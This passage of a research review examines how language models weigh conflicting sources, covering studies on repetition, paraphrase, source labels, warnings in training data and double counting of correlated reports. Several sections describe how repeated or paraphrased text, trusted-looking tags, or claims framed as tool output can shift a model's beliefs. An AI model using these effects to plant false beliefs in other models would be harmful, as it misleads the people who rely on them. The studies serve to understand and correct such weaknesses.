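These figures are counts of problems, so they don't measure how much probability the model gave to the false solution on each one. A model whose probabilities exactly matched the frequencies in its training data would favour the false solution on every problem as soon as that solution was in the majority.

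Random errors had less influence than their frequency would predict. When each problem had four different wrong solutions and one correct one, the 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct solution 36% of the probability, or 31% if we compare only solutions of equal length. A model that matched the frequencies in its training data would have assigned it 20%.

### From arithmetic to disputed claims

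These results apply only partly to disputed claims. The rules of algebra hold for every problem, so a model can learn them from thousands of examples and use them to work out an answer, but it can't work out the date of a letter this way. Careless errors also differ from one another, whereas supporters of a rival theory tend to give the same answer and defend it with the same arguments. A scholarly dispute is therefore closer to the experiment with coherent errors, where the correct solution had no advantage and the model favored whichever solution was more frequent.

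A test on ordinary prose supports this reading. Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and made a false copy of each by replacing names consistently, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of both favoured the true version of new paragraphs only 46% to 49% of the time.

Real disputes also differ from this test because a false theory often conflicts with facts outside the dispute. In another experiment, Krestnikov linked the problems with false rules to other tasks that could expose the errors. The 86-million-parameter model then favoured the correct solution in 61% of comparisons, up from 51%. This suggests related evidence can help, but he measured the effect only with the pairwise test. He makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger, and says that fields with competing bodies of real-world knowledge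 remain untested.

### Learning which sources to trust

Signs of reliability in the text can affect which claims a model favors, apart from how often each claim appears. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented biographies for 1,000 fictional people and gave each person two conflicting sets of facts, written in different styles. They trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on equal numbers of both and checked which facts it assigned higher probability to. It favored facts in newspaper style over those in novel style 64% of the time and over those in social media style 61% of the time. It favored correctly spelled text over misspelled text 60% of the time. The preference for newspaper style was about as strong when the test sentences were written in novel style, so the model wasn't just matching the style of the question.

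The researchers suspected that models favour styles that have usually agreed with the rest of their training data. To test this, they attributed biographies to made-up newspapers from two groups. For some people, extra biographies with no named source supported one group's version, in ratios from 5:5 to 9:1. For other people, the only evidence was one biography from each group. When the support had been equal, the model showed almost no preference between the groups on these other people. The more often one group had agreed with the majority, the more the model favoured it. The same method could reverse the preference for newspaper style over novel style.

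Copying can therefore mislead a model in the same way it misleads truth discovery algorithms. A source that repeats a widely copied mistake will seem reliable, and the model may then believe it on other questions too.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, separated learning about a source from learning what it says. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions stating whom each alias stood for and on questions with answers about the person behind it. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. One tag marked definitions that always matched the answers (an alias defined as Cleopatra, for example, belonged to a queen), and the other marked definitions that never did.

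The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions. All of the new definitions were correct, and nothing in this second stage rewarded treating the tags differently. The model still answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag, so it had learned to take in more from one source than from the other.

The effect was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters, grew with model size, and weakened with larger training batches. When the trusted tag marked true definitions only 95% of the time, and the distrusted tag marked false ones only 95% of the time, the model still relied more on false definitions with the trusted tag than on true ones with the distrusted tag, so trust in a source can override evidence about a particular claim.

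Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no conclusive explanation. One possibility is that, after the first stage, adjusting the model to fit a trusted definition also improves its answers to related questions. The researchers tested only artificial data and warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misconceptions could make a bad source look consistent. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model also did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one, which doesn't fit the simple account that it learns more from definitions tagged as reliable.

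Some evidence suggests that models in use have learned to trust certain sources. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text treat some news outlets as more credible than others, and that the models' ratings correlate with those of the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The study covered only eight outlets, and it notes that the website's ratings are contested.

### When a warning doesn't register

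Much stronger signs of unreliability can also fail to stop a model from believing a document. In *Negation Neglect* (2026), Mayne, McKinney and colleagues generated documents about invented events, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They surrounded each document with detailed warnings that the story was false and trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model from Alibaba, on the result. The table shows how often the model's answers treated such claims as true, averaged over six claims.

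| What the model had seen | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents about the claim | 2.5% |
| Training documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |

The model could understand the warnings when it read them in a prompt, but training on the same text still led it to believe the claim. Adding the true version of events to the training documents reduced belief only to 39.9%. In a smaller model, belief rose above 97% even when claims were labeled as fictional or as having a 3% probability of being true.

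The wording of the denial made a large difference. When the documents said directly that "Ed Sheeran did not win", belief in the two claims tested was 0% and 7%. Training on an article that describes a theory at length and rejects it in a separate paragraph may therefore strengthen a model's belief in the theory, while training on one that denies it sentence by sentence does not.

It is unclear how far this applies to pretraining. The researchers trained an existing model intensively on one claim at a time, whereas pretraining mixes each claim with a huge variety of other text. Models rarely mistake Harry Potter for a real person, although the novels present him as one, but many other documents discuss him as a fictional character, so this doesn't show that a label alone would prevent the mistake. Mayne and colleagues conclude that if models learn in pretraining to discount unreliable sources,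 the mechanism is either weaker than expected or too narrow to cover cases like theirs.

One of the researchers also recalls an unpublished test with equal numbers of documents asserting a claim and directly denying it. For the most outlandish claims, belief ended up near 0% instead of 50%. If that result holds up, a model's earlier training can affect belief much more than the balance of the new documents.

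### Labelling documents with their source

Developers can also tell a model where each document came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average test performance of a standard model with 33% less data.

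Random strings in place of the addresses worked just as well, provided that every document from one site had the same string. Evidently, the strings helped by marking which documents belonged together, and a recognisable name such as "Wikipedia" wasn't necessary. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li had already found that a marker on useful documents helped a model retain their facts when the rest of its training data was junk, even though nothing in the training identified the marker as a sign of quality.

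The label has to be specific to help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores and broad topic labels didn't, and *Beyond URLs* (2025) found a benefit only from fine-grained labels. In experiments with an artificial language, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels made models worse at inferring the type of text from a few words, so the labels helped with long prompts but not with short ones.

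Labels also give users some control over which documents influence an answer. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses before a set of common-sense questions. Their model answered 61% correctly after the address of a trivia site and 54% after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The forum and journal prompts in the earlier example have the same effect, but through writing style rather than an explicit label. However, these studies measured general ability and did not test whether a labelled model sides with the better source when two contradict each other. They show that a model can separate sources, but not that it weights them well.

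### Curation sets the weights by hand

Developers change the counts before training starts, and Gao and colleagues list the usual methods. Deduplication removes repeated documents. Filters keep text that meets simple rules, resembles high-quality sources such as Wikipedia, or gets a good rating from another language model. Developers also choose how much text to use from each domain, and may train the model on some of it several times.

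For a frequency-matching model, a source's weight is the number of its documents that survive, multiplied by the number of times the model sees each one. Suppose that in the opening example, 60 of the 80 documents for A are copies of one press release:

| Step | Documents for A | Documents for B | Best prediction for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Remove 59 copies of the press release | 21 | 20 | 51% |
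| Filter out 10 poorly written pages for A and 2 for B | 11 | 18 | 38% |
| Show six journal articles (1 for A, 5 for B) three times each | 13 | 28 | 32% |

The model's prediction falls from 80% to 32% even though nobody has found any new evidence about the question.

Each step is a rough version of a rule for combining sources. Deduplication adjusts for shared origin, but like the grouping by wording that Bara tested, it can miss reworded copies. Filtering and repetition give some sources more weight, as expert weighting does, but a filter that selects polished or educational prose measures reliability only indirectly. A dataset's weight also applies to every subject in it, so a website that is excellent on chemistry and poor on history gets the same weight on both.

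These choices matter because a few sites supply much of the text. In the collection that Gao and colleagues used, which developers had already filtered for quality, the most common 0.2% of web addresses accounted for about 42% of the data. Developers usually judge such choices by the resulting models' benchmark scores, and Gao and colleagues used the average of ten benchmarks. Disputed questions have no agreed answer to score against, so a benchmark average gives little indication of whether the weights are right for them.

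## Which side does a model take when documents in its prompt conflict?

Conflicting documents in a prompt often carry signs of who wrote them. Early research suggested that models made little use of such signs. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models real web pages with opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models' answers depended heavily on a page's relevance to the question and little on whether it contained scientific references or had a neutral tone. Later experiments vary one feature at a time, which makes it easier to see what affects a model's answers.

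### Which sources models believe

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, wrote pairs of short tables about invented people, buildings and organisations. The tables in each pair differ in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and both versions are equally plausible. The researchers asked 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, to choose between the versions, first without sources and then with an invented source attached to each table. If a model gives version A a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Each pair appeared in both orders, so any tendency to pick the first table cancels out.

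All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without a source. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 ranked government agencies and newspapers above named individuals and social media users, and the overall ranking put government agencies first. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference.

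The preference for government agencies may be partly a preference for expertise, because the researchers matched the agencies to the subject, using a civil registry for details about people, for example. The experiment did not test whether a model would rank an individual expert above an institution that knows less. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, and they doubt that any ranking of sources is right in every context.

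When two equally plausible tables conflict and neither has a source, there is no reason to choose either version. Yet when the researchers added "Can't be answered" as a third option, 8 of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%. Only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half, at 59%. Adding sources lowered that figure to 46%, raised Qwen2.5 14B's from 46% to 56%, and changed most of the others only slightly. Forcing a choice doesn't explain the 11 to 2 majority for institutions over individuals, since 11 of the 13 models produced the same ranking with the third option available.

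### Repetition against credibility

Schuster and colleagues then set the most trusted kind of source against the least trusted, and gave the less trusted side extra support:

| Support for the version that contradicts a government agency | Average shift | Side the models took |
|---|---|---|
| Two social media users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One social media user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
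| Two social media users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |

In both the top and bottom rows, two users disagree with one agency, so a reader who weighed sources would treat the two rows alike. In the middle row, one user has posted the same table twice, which adds no evidence. But a second copy of the text moved the models a long way, even when the same user posted it, while a second user without a second copy hardly moved them. It is less clear how much the second user should count, because two accounts with identical tables may have copied from each other.

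Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a copy of the small model Gemma 3 4B on prompts in which one table appeared twice, penalising it when its answer probabilities differed from those the original model gave without the repetition. They combined this training with an instruction to consider credibility, and tested the result on prompts in which a government agency's table conflicted with an unattributed one. Repeating the unattributed table shifted the original model by 45.9 points but the trained model by only 9.6. The preference for the agency fell much less, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

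The training examples included only newspapers and individuals, so the model had learned something more general than which of those sources to trust. But the method preserves whatever ranking a model already has, good or bad. The repeated tables were also exact copies, which a simple program could remove before they reached the model.

### When the copies are reworded

Reworded copies are harder to remove. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 disputed yes/no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web page passages that answer them. In one experiment, Naphade recorded a model's answer without documents, then added up to ten documents that all supported the opposite answer. These were either distinct or paraphrases of a single document. The table shows how often the model reversed its answer and, when it did,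 how many documents this took on average.

| Model | Reversals, distinct documents | Reversals, paraphrases | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Naphade concludes from the reversal rates that paraphrasing one argument can persuade a model more than distinct support does. The last two columns suggest the opposite, since every model needed fewer distinct documents than paraphrases. Curves for Llama-3.1-70B show the same pattern, with distinct documents ahead at one or two documents and paraphrases overtaking them later.

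Both results can be true because the average number of documents needed includes only questions on which the model reversed its answer, and paraphrases reversed more answers. Out of 100 questions, distinct documents reverse about 63 of Llama's answers and paraphrases about 70. If paraphrases reversed the same 63 answers after the same number of documents, the other seven would need only about five paraphrases each to raise the average from 1.27 to 1.67. A few questions that take more paraphrases to reverse could therefore explain the higher average.

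Paraphrases may have had more chances than distinct passages to change an answer, which would inflate their reversal rate. The dataset contains fewer than five passages on each side of an average question, whereas a program can produce any number of paraphrases. One of the paper's captions is also worded more cautiously than its conclusion, describing paraphrases as "often matching or approaching the power of distinct evidence".

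The experiment supports the claim that models discount paraphrases far too little, which is worrying because paraphrases add no evidence. It does not establish the broader claim that a paraphrase persuades more than a new document, and for the first two documents the reverse seems to be true.

When the prompt already held one passage on each side, the models reversed their answers less often, and adding more paraphrases soon had little effect. Llama-3.1-70B then responded more to distinct documents than to paraphrases, although paraphrases still had more effect on smaller models in some cases. This setup may be the more realistic test, since a search on a disputed question often returns both sides.

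Asking a model which document mattered is an unreliable way to detect these effects. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn. The model named the right one on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing among about nine documents per question. Some of the misses may have been near ties, but the model was clearly poor at identifying which document influenced its answer most.

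### Knowing which source is better

A model may fail to favour the better source because it has not identified which source is better. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested this with 500 fictional cases and 13 models. In one case, two observers disagree about which cabinet a binder is in. One observer's earlier reports were right seven times out of eight, and the other's four times out of eight. In separate prompts, the researchers asked which observer had the better record and which cabinet the evidence supported. They then swapped the two records, changed nothing else, and asked again.

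| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

Berend and Kontorovich's formula gives an observer with seven right answers out of eight the weight of a source that is 80% reliable, and an observer with four out of eight a weight of zero. If nothing else separates the two claims, the credence in the better observer's claim should be 80%. A model that has to choose should then follow the better observer every time, as GPT-6 Sol did.

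But the cases also include a trusted record of where the binder was earlier in the day. Someone who thinks binders rarely move could reasonably rely on that record regardless of the observers' histories. Zhang and colleagues therefore count neither choice as correct, and a small effect isn't proof of a mistake.

A further experiment, which varied the prompt but not the evidence, makes it unlikely that the models had a settled reason to ignore the track records. When the researchers restated the relevant facts just before the question, the effect of the swap on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1 point to 26. Arranging those facts in a ledger by source made no further difference. When the researchers added a general rule to the ledger to consider track records, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the timing of events, the effect rose to 64 points. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B ignored track records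 under every version of the prompt, but the rule made it respond more to whether reports came from separate evidence.

The results on repetition are more encouraging in these cases, where each report cites the original record it comes from, than in the tables about invented people. Repeating a report changed GPT-5.4's choices by 2.7 points, and having a second messenger pass on the same record added 1.3. When the second messenger had an independent record instead, the change was 75 points. Other models were less consistent. Repetition alone moved Claude Opus 4.7 by 17 points and GPT-6 Sol by 23 points in the opposite direction. Because these cases have no exact right answer, they show whether a model notices that reports share an origin, but not whether it discounts them by the right amount.

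### How much stored knowledge counts against a document

Invented facts keep a model's own opinion out of the experiment, but a model often has one before it reads anything. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how such opinions combine with a suggested answer. They summarise the result in a law that is easiest to read on the log-odds scale:

new log-odds = w × old log-odds + φ

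The odds compare the suggested answer with any one alternative. The prior weight w is how much the model's earlier view counts. The evidence tilt φ is how far the suggestion itself moves the model. This tilt can depend on the source, the wording and the result of any check the model makes.

Under Bayes' rule, w is exactly 1, because a new report doesn't cancel prior knowledge. The tilt is then the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the suggested answer is right divided by its probability if the alternative is right.

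In one of the paper's examples, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is actually 127. Suppose a model would give 127 a probability of 90% and 137 a probability of 10% on its own, and that the calculator's output multiplies the odds of 137 by four. The model's final confidence in the wrong answer then depends on w:

| Prior weight w | Confidence in 137 after the calculator's output |
|---|---|
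| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 31% |
| 0.65 | 49% |
| 0.4 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 72% |

To measure w, Kawada and Kellis recorded the probabilities a model gave to several possible answers before showing it any suggestion. They then presented wrong answers one at a time, as a tool's output or a user's claim, and recorded the probabilities again. The slope relating the new log-odds to the old ones is w. It was between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models solving arithmetic problems, and below 1 in 51 combinations of models and other tasks, including word problems, logic and physics. All of the models therefore gave too little weight to their earlier probabilities.

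Models discounted their priors more when a suggestion came from a tool (prior weight between 0.00 and 0.44) than when it came from a user (between 0.30 and 0.85). Gemma-4-E4B's prior weight was zero with tools, so its earlier preference between two answers made no difference to the result. All nine models also accepted wrong answers more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", although anyone can type either phrase.

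The evidence tilts were large, at 7 to 36 on the natural log scale. A tilt of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100, which can be reasonable. If a calculator is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over 100 wrong values, it gives each wrong value only 0.1% of the time, so its output justifies a tilt of 6.8. To justify a tilt of 36, the calculator would have to make fewer than one error in a trillion answers.

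The law fits the suggested answer better than the other answers. In its simple form, a suggestion of 137 should change the relative odds of 127 and 138 only through w. In practice, part of the tilt spread to values near the suggested one, so Kawada and Kellis treat the law as an approximation for the full set of answers.

The same suggestion can help a weak solver and harm a strong one. When models were shown a slightly wrong answer, their success rate rose from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems they almost never solved unaided, but fell from 100% to 41% on problems they always solved unaided. So a tool that is right, say, 80% of the time may help on hard problems and hurt on easy ones.

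A model is also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it already tended to make that mistake. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, but comparable wrong answers only 6%. Bayes' rule also favours answers that seemed more probable beforehand, so this isn't a fault in itself. It becomes dangerous when the tool and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

Multiple-choice tests give similar results. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, gave 27 models questions on common sense and mathematics, along with claims from a user, a document or both. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. Models whose own answer was wrong accepted a correct claim 78% to 90% of the time on average, but models whose own answer was right kept it against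 a wrong claim only 31% to 41% of the time. Although a model can't identify wrong claims in advance, one that is usually right should not change its answer so readily because of a single unsupported sentence.

Kawada and Kellis found that size alone did not determine how a model used evidence. Naphade reports that DeepSeek-R1-8B shifted about ten times as much as Llama-3.1-70B after reading the documents. But the reported figures closely match the change in each model's average probability of "yes", in which shifts in opposite directions cancel out. A curve fitted to ten other model checkpoints suggests a much smaller difference, with average shifts of about 15 points at 8 billion parameters and 12 points at 70 billion.

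### Does the order matter?

Kawada and Kellis's law predicts that later messages will count for more. The second message acts on the view that the first has produced, so the model discounts the first message along with everything else it previously believed:

new log-odds = w × (w × old log-odds + φ₁) + φ₂

Suppose a model starts at 50% and reads a message that should multiply the odds of a claim by four, then one that should divide them by four. If w is 0.4, the model ends at 30%, or at 70% if the messages arrive in the opposite order. Under Bayes' rule it would end at 50% either way. Order also affected the result in the earlier example of the person who averaged her credence with each peer's in turn.

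The arithmetic tests confirmed the direction of this effect. They also confirmed that a second message agreeing with the first adds less than the first did. An exact repeat added much less than the law predicts, in sharp contrast to the repeated tables. The two experiments differ in models, task and format, and neither shows which of these differences matters.

Other studies found different order effects. When Naphade gave models one document on each side, they were more likely to keep their original answer if the document supporting it came first, though the difference was small (3.5% for Llama-3.1-70B). Zhang and colleagues found large effects in both directions in some models. Moving a claim from second place to first made Qwen3.5-27B 44 points less likely to choose it and InternVL3.5-14B 39 points more likely. For GPT-6 Sol and Kimi-K2.6, the change was at most 1 point.

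GPT-6 Sol took time into account. When the researchers changed the hour of a reported event, its choices changed by almost 100 points. That is sensible, because a report of an event at noon is better evidence of where a binder is at two o'clock than a report of an event at eight in the morning. The position of a paragraph in the prompt is not evidence of where the binder is.

The size of an order effect can also change with the rest of the prompt, even for the same model. Adding irrelevant text about as long as the evidence ledger cut the effect in Qwen3.5-27B from 42 points to 16, but doubled it in Qwen3.5-9B. To check whether order influenced an answer, a user can ask again with the documents reversed.

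### Do models that reason do better?

Many of these results come from small models that had to answer immediately. Schuster and colleagues read the probabilities of the letters A and B without letting the model reason first, and they warn that other methods might give different results. Naphade asked for step-by-step reasoning and found that average probabilities moved by less than half a point. But the request came after the model had already answered, so this was a weak test of what reasoning can do.

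Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopedia Britannica* to fan fiction. In the prompts, they labelled each document with its source and told the models to disregard untrustworthy ones. The table shows how often the models used information from an unreliable source or otherwise failed to give the right answer. Of the four models, only GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. The ranges cover different sources.

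| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer from a single unreliable source | 99–100% | 96–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
| Choose between a reliable and an unreliable source | 10–34% | 1–7% | 1–28% | 3–29% |
| Keep unreliable claims out of a summary | 20–79% | 24–79% | 41–87% | 5–67% |

Reasoning helped most when two sources contradicted each other. In these cases, o3's error rate was 8% or lower in 11 of the 12 pairings. But when nothing contradicted the unreliable source, o3 and o4-mini repeated it almost every time. In summaries, o3 did worse than GPT-4o with most pairs of sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but then named a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

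Reasoning may also help by letting a model work out the answer itself. In tests by Li and colleagues, switching on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode raised its unaided accuracy in mathematics from 50% to 95%. A correct claim from a document multiplied the odds of a right answer by 16 without thinking, but by only 3.4 with it. On common-sense questions, where thinking barely improved accuracy, this multiplier rose from 17 to 22. Disputes about the date of a letter or the effects of a drug are more like the common-sense questions than the mathematical ones.

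Some models do not use the chance to reason. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models logic puzzles that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. Eleven of the models rejected at least 90% of wrong solutions when asked to check them with room to write out their reasoning. When the same solutions appeared as suggestions during puzzle-solving, the models adopted 93% to 100% of those they had rejected. On physics and biology problems, ten of the twelve typically wrote no more than 33 tokens of reasoning, although they had room for 4,096. Gemma-4-31B was an exception. It adopted 93% of wrong suggestions when it had to answer immediately, 45% after its shortest stretches of reasoning and 21% after its longest.

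The track-record tests include more recent models, but they don't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences. Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models with thinking switched off and the commercial models with their providers' standard settings. That might explain why Qwen3.8-27B ignored the swap, but not why GPT-5.4 changed its choices by 6 points and GPT-6 Sol by 100. The 30- and 34-point figures for repeated tables are therefore a poor guide to how much repetition would move a current reasoning model, and so are its developer's name and its ability to identify the better source.

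A forced choice also doesn't show how confident the model is. GPT-6 Sol followed the observer with the better record every time, and it would have done so whether it was 55% or 99% confident in that observer's claim. The track records alone support about 80% confidence.

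## Do models discount reports that come from the same source?

Testing whether a model discounts reports from the same source by the right amount requires questions with known right answers. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali wrote 2,976 small puzzles of this kind for *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. In each puzzle, a hidden state is either 1 or 0, and two sources each give three reports about it, such as "The state is 1." Each report is right 65% of the time. Across puzzles, the correlation between errors in the same source's reports ranges from none to complete.

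The prompt gives the starting probability, the source of every report, and how reliable and how correlated the reports are. The model only has to combine the evidence and state a probability.

### What three agreeing reports are worth

Each source has its own reading of the state, which is right with probability a. Each of its reports repeats that reading but flips it with probability e. The researchers changed a and e together to vary the correlation between reports from one source while keeping every report's reliability at 0.65. The correlation ranges from 0, where the reading is always right and the reports' errors are independent, to 1, where every report repeats the reading and the second and third add no information.

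The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth. The last column shows the credence they justify if the starting credence is 50%.

| Correlation | Second report adds | Third report adds | All three together | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 65% |

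Clemen and Winkler's formula, which is exact for Gaussian errors, would give 1.88 and 1.36 in the middle rows.

The discount applies only when a source's reports agree. If two reports are 1 and one is 0, the three give the same evidence as a single report of 1, however correlated they are. The probability of such a split, in any given order, is e(1-e) × 0.65 if the state is 1 and e(1-e) × 0.35 if it is 0. The factor e(1-e) cancels in the ratio of these probabilities, leaving 0.65/0.35, the ratio for a single report.

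### One puzzle worked out

Suppose the starting credence is 50% and the correlation is 0.3, which makes a = 0.749 and e = 0.199. The first source reports 1 every time, and the second reports 1, then 0, then 1.

The probability of three 1s from the first source is

- a(1-e)³ + (1-a)e³ = 0.387 if the state is 1
- (1-a)(1-e)³ + ae³ = 0.135 if the state is 0

These reports therefore multiply the odds that the state is 1 by 0.387/0.135, or 2.87. The second source's split multiplies them by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. The odds become 5.33 to 1, so the right credence is 84%.

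Someone who treated all six reports as independent would count five in favour and one against, a margin of four, and arrive at 92%. Someone who used only the earliest report from each source would count two in favour and arrive at 78%. If the second source's dissenting report had come first, the same method would have given 50%.

### Two models were almost exact

Shao and colleagues gave the puzzles to four commercial models and two open ones. From the answers they estimated how much weight each model gave to three agreeing reports from one source, again in units of one independent report:

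| Model | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

Opus came within 0.001 of the right probability on 2,974 of 2,976 puzzles, and Sol did so on 2,975. In a further test, the researchers replaced one report with a copy or paraphrase of an earlier report, labelled with the original's number. Both models treated copies and paraphrases alike, and gave a new report exactly the right amount of extra weight.

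Haiku overcounted at every level. It gave three reports a weight of 2.9 even when they only repeated each other, which turns a credence of 50% into about 86% instead of 65%. Luna undercounted, mostly staying close to the starting probability and giving that probability as its answer on more than half of the puzzles. The weights describe Opus and Sol very accurately but the other models only roughly, because their answers were less regular.

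Haiku and Luna may understand shared origin despite their errors. They ran with reasoning switched off, while Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, though at a low setting. Haiku could still write out some working in its answer. When a later version of the prompt told it not to, its average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and the number of its answers within 0.001 of the right one fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. A lack of room to calculate therefore caused at least some of Haiku's errors.

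### The cost of counting each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. The researchers tested a version of this instruction that told models to use only the earliest report from each source. They measured error as the squared distance between the model's probability and the correct one, which is also how far its expected Brier score exceeds the best possible. The table shows how the instruction changed that error, so positive numbers mean the model got worse.

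| Model | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.0440 | +0.0228 | +0.0123 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.0441 | +0.0230 | +0.0123 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.0295 | +0.0066 | -0.0095 | -0.0302 |
| GPT-6 Luna | -0.0140 | -0.0022 | -0.0047 | -0.0030 |

Opus and Sol got worse because they followed the instruction, giving the answer that the rule implies on every puzzle. When the reports were independent, this worsened their expected Brier score from 0.133 to 0.177. The best possible score with only one report per source is 0.178, so they gained almost nothing from the other four reports.

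For Haiku, the instruction helped when reports mostly repeated each other and hurt when they didn't. With the instruction, Luna improved on puzzles with independent reports, even though it hardly followed the rule. It gave the rule's answer on those puzzles 165 times out of 744, and in 164 of these cases that answer was just the starting probability. Luna's improvements at the other levels were too small to distinguish from zero. So checking that a model follows such an instruction doesn't show that the instruction helps.

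The cost also depends on what "count once" means. The researchers calculated the error of several rules without running any model:

| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all reports as independent | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Use each source's earliest report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Use the majority of each source's reports | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

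At a correlation of 0.3, using only the earliest report from each source is worse than double counting. Taking the majority of each source's reports is better than both, because a single stray report then can't represent the whole source. Whether models would follow the majority rule as faithfully is untested.

The researchers also tried a milder note stating that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one source add whatever the described process implies, and that the model should avoid counting them too much or too little. This note did almost no harm to any of the four commercial models, but it did little for Haiku with fully repetitive reports, where Haiku most needed help. It reduced Haiku's error there by 0.0027, compared with 0.0302 for the blunt instruction.

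Shao and colleagues mention a related side effect reported in *Copies or Sources?* (2026), by Gao, Li, Yu and colleagues. Statements about where documents came from also weakened the influence of documents that were not copies, by 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale. This loss is small, since a drop of 0.12 lowers a credence of 80% to 78%.

### When the numbers are missing

Real documents don't include a figure for how correlated they are. In an exploratory test on 998 of the puzzles, Shao and colleagues withheld a, e and the correlation, and described the dependence only as low, moderate, high or very high. They still gave the starting probability and the reliability of a single report.

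Both models had previously come within 0.001 of the right answer on all 998 puzzles. Now Opus came that close to the original answer on 319 and Sol on 435. Most of these matches probably didn't require knowing the correlation, because in 276 puzzles the reports cancel out and the starting probability is correct. But the models couldn't be expected to match the original answer exactly, because it depends on numbers they no longer had.

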